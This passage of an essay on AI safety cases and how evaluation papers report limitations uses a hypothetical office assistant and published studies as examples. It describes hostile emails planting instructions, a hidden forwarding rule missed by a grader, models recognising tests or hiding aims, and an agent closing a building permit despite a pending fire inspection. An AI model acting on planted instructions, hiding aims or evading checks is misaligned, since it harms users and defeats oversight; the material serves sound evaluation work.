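The office assistant's developer can't borrow such a safety case from the company that supplies its model, because nobody there has examined the assistant's payment tool or its prompts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for applying the method to the most capable models, excludes developers who build products on those models from its definition of a frontier developer.

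Official guidance leaves the developer a lot of freedom. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an international network of institutes that includes the UK's finished its first best-practice document on evaluation in July, and its members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents. In October, the AI Security Institute acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk. The institute offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort and isn't seeking to impose requirements.

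### Do safety cases invite confirmation?

Someone writing a safety case is trying to persuade people that a system is safe, and so has a motive to collect supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so developers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

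One response is to assign someone to find the faults. In the procedure that 卜 describes, someone other than the author looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. The senior leaders who review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. OpenAI also signed agreements in November with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

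These measures help, though they don't fully resolve Westover's concern. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, since people at one level of management may share the same incentives. He also worries about arguments that work by listing risks, which can cover only the risks somebody has listed. The outside assessors have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If there is no agreed way to judge the argument, independent assessors will have to use their own judgement too.

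The objection is weaker for an office assistant than for a frontier model. An outsider can check in an afternoon whether the bank rejects a payment of $501, and the company knows what a wrong payment would cost. No comparable check exists for a frontier model's hidden aims. The developer can also reduce the temptation to explain away bad results by writing down, before the tests begin, what observation would refute each claim.

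### The office assistant's threats

Suppose the developer has results from the 1,000 clean simulated runs, the 200 fixed hostile emails, and a first supervised stage. In that stage, 50 employees gave the assistant 10,000 tasks, and reviewers saw no attempted leak. The bank rejects any payment above $500 and pays only accounts on an approved list.

| Threat | Evidence held | Strongest claim it supports | Assumption carrying the most weight | Observation that would void the claim |
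|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaks private data by mistake | 1,000 clean simulated runs and 10,000 supervised tasks with no attempted leak seen | It attempts a leak in at most about 0.04% of tasks like those of the 50 employees | Reviewers catch 80% of attempted leaks | Reviewers catch only half of the faulty drafts that the developer plants |
| The assistant pays an invoice twice after a lost connection | No test of how often; the $500 limit | Each wrong payment costs at most $500 | The limit applies to every payment route the assistant can use | A payment above $500 goes through |
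| An employee asks for a file without permission | Simulated runs in which colleagues accept the first refusal | In the simulator, it refused people who asked once | It could have opened the file in those runs | The logs show that it never found the file |
| An outsider plants an instruction in an email | 200 fixed emails, two of which worked | This version resisted 198 of these 200 emails | The grader recorded every effect of each email | A second look at the logs reveals a forwarding rule that the grader missed |
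| An outsider sends a forged invoice with new bank details | The approved list of accounts | The bank won't pay the new account | Only a person can add an account to the list | The assistant adds or changes an account |
| The model has hidden aims | The same runs and supervised tasks | Nobody has seen a sign of this in the records | The records show what the assistant really did | The assistant's record disagrees with the mail server's |

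The two claims about the bank hold whatever the model does, but they are narrow. A hundred duplicate payments of $500 would still cost $50,000, and the approved list doesn't prevent payments to a dishonest supplier who is already on it.

The other claims depend on the assistant's behaviour, and most of them establish much less than the company wants to know. More runs of the same kind would add little about employee misuse, hostile emails or hidden aims. The developer needs testers who persist with improper requests, testers who adapt their hostile emails, and an audit that looks for hidden aims. Tool faults are easier to test, because the developer can interrupt the payment connection in a sandbox and count the duplicate payments.

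Somebody also has to watch for the observations in the last column and know how to respond. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants a plan ready to pause all affected training runs as soon as a new problem might invalidate the safety case. The office assistant's plan might require the company to suspend the assistant's access to payments and payroll files the same day if its record of a sent message ever differs from the mail server's.

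### A scope statement and the changes that end it

The developer could put this at the top of the release memo:

> These results cover release 3 of the assistant with its current model, its current prompts, its mail, file and payment tools, and the bank controls turned on. They come from simulated tasks and from supervised work by 50 employees, all in English, with up to 50 steps per task. We measured accidental leaks, responses to single requests for restricted files, and responses to 200 fixed hostile emails. We lacked the staff and time to test employees who keep asking for restricted files, attackers who adapt, tools that fail, or whether the assistant has hidden aims, so these risks remain open. We excluded altered prompts and memory because only two administrators can change them. The results do not support unsupervised use or use by other companies.

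Long explains that safety assurance continues until a system goes out of service. The scope statement therefore needs support from a new test whenever one of its terms changes.

A new model affects every claim about behaviour, because it may recognise more tests or complete hijackings that its predecessor attempted but failed to complete. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. The UK institute's incident in July followed from a decision about internet access that the institute had made for weaker models.

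A new tool can add a harm, a route of attack, or both. If the assistant gains a web browser, strangers can reach it through any page it opens, and it can send data out without using the mail server. The mail filter then no longer covers every way data can leave, so the developer has to repeat the leak tests as well as test the browser.

New users change both the mix of tasks and who might misuse the assistant. Results from 50 volunteers in one office don't carry over to a finance department, let alone to another company with different files and permissions. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside customers. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. The office assistant's developer could hold similar reviews before opening it to the whole company and before selling it to others.

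A developer who removes human approval, raises the payment limit or allows longer tasks should run new tests of the actions affected. After a small edit to the prompt, the developer can start by rerunning the fixed set of tests, which takes little effort. If the results change, the developer should repeat the rest of the tests. Even if they don't, it should still run the adaptive tests on a regular schedule.

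A test can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. If someone publishes a new way to hijack assistants that read mail, thieves can try it the same day, and the result from the 200 older emails won't show whether the new method works.

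## What a limitations section should say

A scope statement tells readers what a developer tested. A limitations section should tell them how the test differed from real use and how much that difference could change the result, but most authors only say that a difference exists.

### What authors report now

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, although nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". About half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

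The review recorded how authors chose their test items but didn't count how many justified the choice. In 12.3% of articles, the authors relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they partly relied on it. Only 17.1% of articles used any random sampling. These shares are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same article often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

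Yu and colleagues coded the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed for which risks they covered, how they quantified them, and how they connected their measurements to the world. About 94% acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. But 68% tested only isolated, single-turn exchanges, and only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The reviewers describe their exact counts as indicative, but the two reviews suggest that authors acknowledge uncertainty far more often than they measure it.

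Conference rules have made limitations sections nearly universal in language research. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,067 of them from two major conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Fewer than 10% of papers had such a section before the conferences began requiring one in 2022 and 2023, and by late 2025 every paper did. The researchers used a language model to sort the statements into types. At EMNLP 2025, the median section was 139 words, and the average section mentioned three types of limitation, which leaves under 50 words for each.

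Limited scope, such as testing only small models or one language, appeared in about 30% of limitations sections in 2020 and over 65% in 2025. Authors also tended to follow a limitation with future work. When the statement after a limitation wasn't another limitation, it concerned future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% if the statements had been in random order. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section without any explicit limitation. Some only proposed an extension, leaving readers to infer that the study hadn't covered it. As Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge, their data capture "what is said rather than what is true", so they can't measure how often authors left out the most serious problem.

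### Two specimens

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 models in 1,072 simulated scenarios. In one, a simulated user presses the agent to hurry with a building permit because people are due to move in. The agent looks up the records, which show that the fire-safety inspection is still pending, and closes the permit anyway. Across all models, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B.

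The paper's limitations section lists features of real use that the simulator can't fully reproduce: ambiguous surroundings, unreliable tools, and the tension between finishing a task and staying safe. It also proposes three steps to make the tests more realistic. Researchers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to test copies of real applications, and finally run the agents in limited, monitored workflows where a person approves any consequential action.

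This is a good research plan, and another laboratory could follow it. But Jia and colleagues don't say whether the missing features make 47.1% too high or too low. Tool failures could raise or lower the rate. The limitations section also omits something more important to most readers, which is that the simulated user is an adaptive attacker who pressures the agent throughout the run. Few office workers behave like that, so the rate is probably much higher than in ordinary use.

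The section also doesn't mention that each run was limited to four turns, or that one model, GPT-5.4, helped write the scenarios, built the tools, played the attacker and served as the main judge. The researchers had checked both by repeating 180 scenarios with up to ten turns and comparing GPT-5.4's verdicts with those of three other models and human annotators. Including those results could have given readers an idea of the size of the errors. As it stands, readers can use the paper to compare models under the same pressure and to choose weaknesses to investigate, but not to predict how often an office assistant will act unsafely.

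OpenAI's paper on replaying real conversations gives readers more to work with. Williams and colleagues write that their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled, and that their results do not show the method would survive a sudden change in what models can do. They also give an example of a failure that the method would probably miss, a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations when the simulation covers one million. If conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is

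$$1-\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{10^6}\approx 9.5\%$$

The simulation would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of producing the catastrophe. A reader can redo this calculation for any other harm. The paper suggests that sampling riskier conversations could reduce the number needed, but says this wouldn't help if old conversations never trigger the new failure.

A company with an office assistant can't use the forecasts directly, because the ChatGPT experiments excluded business accounts and conversations with attachments. The paper mentions these exclusions when it describes the data, but not among the limitations. The discussion of changing traffic also doesn't say how large the error might be, although the researchers had measured one case, in which a few months' change in conversations led to an error of at most about 2.5× for GPT-5.4.

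### The parts of a useful limitation

A limitation is most useful when it includes six things:

1. **The claim it restricts.** A simulator with unusually hostile users weakens a claim about how often an agent fails in ordinary work, but not a claim that it can fail.
2. **The mechanism.** "The simulated users were unrealistic" is too vague to check. "The simulated users never asked twice" tells readers what to look for in their own setting.
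3. **The likely direction of the error.** Readers need to know whether the real rate is probably higher or lower. If the authors don't know, they should write that.
4. **Its size, or a bound.** Even a wide range helps if it shows whether the error could change a decision.
5. **The evidence for the direction and size.** This could be a small comparison with real use, a rerun with one feature changed, or only the authors' judgement, as long as they label it as such.
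6. **What would settle it.** The authors should name a test and the result that would prove them wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that has most of these parts. Project maintainers would not have merged about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests. The score alone would therefore overstate the number of useful fixes by a factor of about two, because the tests check whether code works but not whether a maintainer would accept it.

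When a limitations section gives the size of an error as a percentage, it should also give the original and corrected scores, so that readers know what the percentage refers to. Kirgis and colleagues write in their abstract that faulty tasks led τ-bench to understate one measure of agents' performance by "nearly 50%". Suppose an agent scored 20% on a faulty test and 40% on the corrected one. The first score is 50% below the second, but a reader who knew only the first score and the size of the error might add half of 20% and conclude that the corrected score was 30%.

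### The office assistant's limitation, rewritten

The office assistant's developer might write, "Our simulator may not reflect real-world conditions." Readers learn nothing about this simulator from that sentence, because it is true of every simulator.

Suppose the developer is writing the release memo before any supervised use, and knows that simulated colleagues always accepted the first refusal. It watches employees try the assistant on 300 tasks in a test office. In 15 of them, someone without permission keeps asking for a file. The developer then runs 200 new simulations with persistent colleagues, and the assistant leaks in eight. It can now replace the vague sentence with this:

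> We found no leaks in 1,000 simulated runs, but every simulated colleague accepted the first refusal. In 15 of the 300 tasks we observed with employees, someone without permission kept asking. When we simulated such people in 200 more runs, the assistant leaked in eight. Our original result is therefore probably too low. We estimate that persistent requests would cause leaks in about 0.2% of tasks, or 100 a day at full scale, with a plausible range of 25 to 310 a day. This assumes that real people persist in much the same way as our simulated ones. We could test the estimate in supervised use, where we expect about 20 attempted leaks in 10,000 tasks.

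The estimate is the share of tasks with a persistent person (5%) multiplied by the leak rate in the new runs (4%). The range runs from the product of the lower ends of the two 95% intervals to the product of their upper ends, which makes it somewhat wider than a 95% interval.

The last sentence of the limitation makes it a testable prediction. If reviewers caught 80% of attempted leaks, they should see about 16 attempts in 10,000 tasks. Even at the bottom of the range, if the tasks were independent, they would have only about a 2% chance of seeing none. Reviewers saw none in the supervised stage described in the previous section, so the developer would have to lower its estimate for those 50 employees.

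Developers won't be able to describe every limitation fully. If no tool ever failed in the simulator, the developer may have to write that the effect of tool failures on leaks is unknown and that it plans to test this by interrupting the mail connection in a set of sandbox runs. Readers still learn what could affect leaks and how the developer plans to check.

Authors also have to decide which limitations deserve this much space. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed and surveyed 30 researchers while developing *REAL ML*, a guide to writing about limitations. One participant said that machine learning researchers kept asking for a "Richter scale" to show which limitations were the most serious. Estimating how much each limitation could affect the result provides a rough scale. A flaw that could hide 100 leaks a day should come before one that could hide two, unless the two would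 be far more damaging.

### Limits in the title, abstract and headline figure

Many people who use a result will read only the abstract or see a chart in someone else's presentation. If the main claim would mislead them without a restriction, the restriction must appear in the title, the abstract and the headline figure as well as in the limitations section. Smaller limitations can appear in the limitations section alone. Smith and colleagues note that some biomedical publications already require authors to state limitations in the abstract.

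The abstracts of the two specimens leave out restrictions that matter, while the abstract by Kirgis and colleagues includes its main one.

| Paper | Main claim in the abstract | Restriction found only further on |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Agents face "substantial behavioral safety risks", with an average unsafe rate of 47.1% | The tools were simulated, and an adaptive attacker pressed the agent |
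| Williams and colleagues | Replay gives informative forecasts and beats forecasts from difficult prompts | It did not beat the assumption that rates stay the same, and the data excluded business accounts and attachments |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Faulty tasks led to an underestimate of nearly 50% | None of this kind, because the abstract names the one benchmark concerned |

In their abstract, Jia and colleagues also say their scenarios capture risks in "real-world task execution", so a reader could easily mistake 47.1% for a rate in real use. One more sentence would prevent this misreading: "All tools were simulated, and a simulated user pressed the agent to act unsafely."

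The title of OpenAI's paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes the method's purpose. The abstract accurately calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "outcome-blinded" but omits that the main ones were made after the model's release. The caption of the first figure is more carefully worded, stating that the method's advantage applies to failures whose rates changed by at least 1.5×.

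For the office assistant, the memo's headline could be "No leaks in 1,000 simulated runs in which colleagues accepted the first refusal" instead of "No leaks in 1,000 runs". A manager who reads only the headline will then know that the test didn't include colleagues who kept asking after a refusal.

### Objections to frank limitations

More than half of the participants in the study by Smith and colleagues raised the concern that disclosing limitations makes rejection more likely. One said that a paper could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another said that researchers overstate how widely their results apply because reviewers value general results. The study documents participants' fears rather than actual rejections, and its volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject.

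When Smith and colleagues wrote, they knew of no major machine learning conference that required a limitations section. If a conference requires one, authors no longer stand out by including it, but they can still fill it with harmless admissions. Some participants suggested giving reviewers standard guidance on how to judge limitations. That guidance could tell reviewers to ask for the direction and size of the most serious limitation, and to count it against the author if either is missing. A company would need a similar rule for its release memos, because a manager who wants to launch can discourage frankness as effectively as a reviewer can.

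Requiring authors to state limitations can also produce boilerplate. *BAGELS* (2025), a project on extracting limitations from papers automatically, warns that authors sometimes respond with generic or irrelevant terms. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that about 97% of the pairings between a research area and a type of limitation did not differ significantly from the average for the field. This is weaker evidence of boilerplate than it seems, because with 1,160 pairings and a strict statistical correction, the study could have missed many real differences, and because two detailed, unrelated limitations can both count as "limited scope". A more direct check is whether the sentence could appear unchanged in another paper. The rewritten limitation about the office simulator passes this check because it includes counts of persistent colleagues, which the original sentence lacked. It is also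 longer than most, so a 139-word section has room for one such limitation but not three.

The most serious objection is that people who dislike a warning will quote its limitations to dismiss it. If a paper says only that its simulator may be unrealistic, a critic can easily do this by assuming that every error exaggerates the danger. Stating whether an error overstates or understates the danger makes the warning harder to dismiss. The developer's admission that simulated colleagues gave up too soon, for example, is a reason to worry more about leaks, and nobody can fairly use it to argue that the assistant is safer than the test suggested.

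A limitations section should also state which claim each limitation restricts. For example, the pressure in the building-permit scenario makes the failure rate a poor guide to how often agents would fail in ordinary work. But an agent still closed a permit after reading that a fire-safety inspection was pending, and a company that uses agents for similar work has good reason to test for that failure.

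Overstated warnings can also do harm. One participant in the *REAL ML* study compared speculative limitations to health warnings that last for decades without anyone testing them. If a limitations section names a test that would settle the question, readers know when to drop the warning. Likewise, the developer should withdraw its estimate of 100 leaks a day if supervised use contradicts it.

### What checklists ask about deployment

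Three published sets of questions give authors more guidance on what to put in a limitations section than a bare requirement to include one, but they differ in how much they cover deployment.

| Checklist | What it asks about deployment | What an author would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | How well the results hold in other settings, how faithfully the study matches the problem that motivated it, and what practitioners and affected people need to know | The direction and size of the error |
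| Bean and colleagues | Whether the test items represent the full range of tasks, and how the benchmark relates to real applications | How common each task is in real use |
| Yu and colleagues | Which risks and deployment conditions the benchmark assumes, how common each type of request is, and whether invented data resembles real use | Whether the benchmark's rate is too high or too low |

Smith and colleagues adapted a four-step process from medical research, in which authors explain where a limitation arose, what effect it could have, which alternatives they rejected and why, and what they did to reduce the problem. This is a good way to reveal the choices behind a study. The guide's effect on finished papers is unknown, since only four researchers tried the near-final version without help. The checklist by Bean and colleagues is stricter about statistics and includes uncertainty estimates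 for all main scores. These estimates cover chance variation among test runs, but a simulator with unrealistic coworkers can still produce a precise estimate of the wrong rate.

Yu and colleagues come closest to asking for a failure rate in deployment, because they recommend weighting failures by how common each type of request is. The paper includes the inputs, so readers can check the multiplication. Two of its four results are wrong, and correcting them reverses the order of those two risks. For sexual content, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 15.2% of requests, and such requests made up 5.93% of real conversations. The product is about 0.9%, but the paper gives 0.12%. For violence and extremism, the product is about 0.15%, but the paper gives 1.15%.

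They also suggest borrowing safety margins from engineering. A bridge designer multiplies the expected load by a safety factor, and a benchmark author could similarly allow for gaps in coverage and changes in use. This approach treats a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment, which is reasonable for a test with cooperative colleagues but wrong for one that contains far more hostile tasks than real work does. In the earlier example of such a test, the office assistant's measured failure rate was already about twenty times its deployed rate, so doubling it as a precaution would have increased the error.
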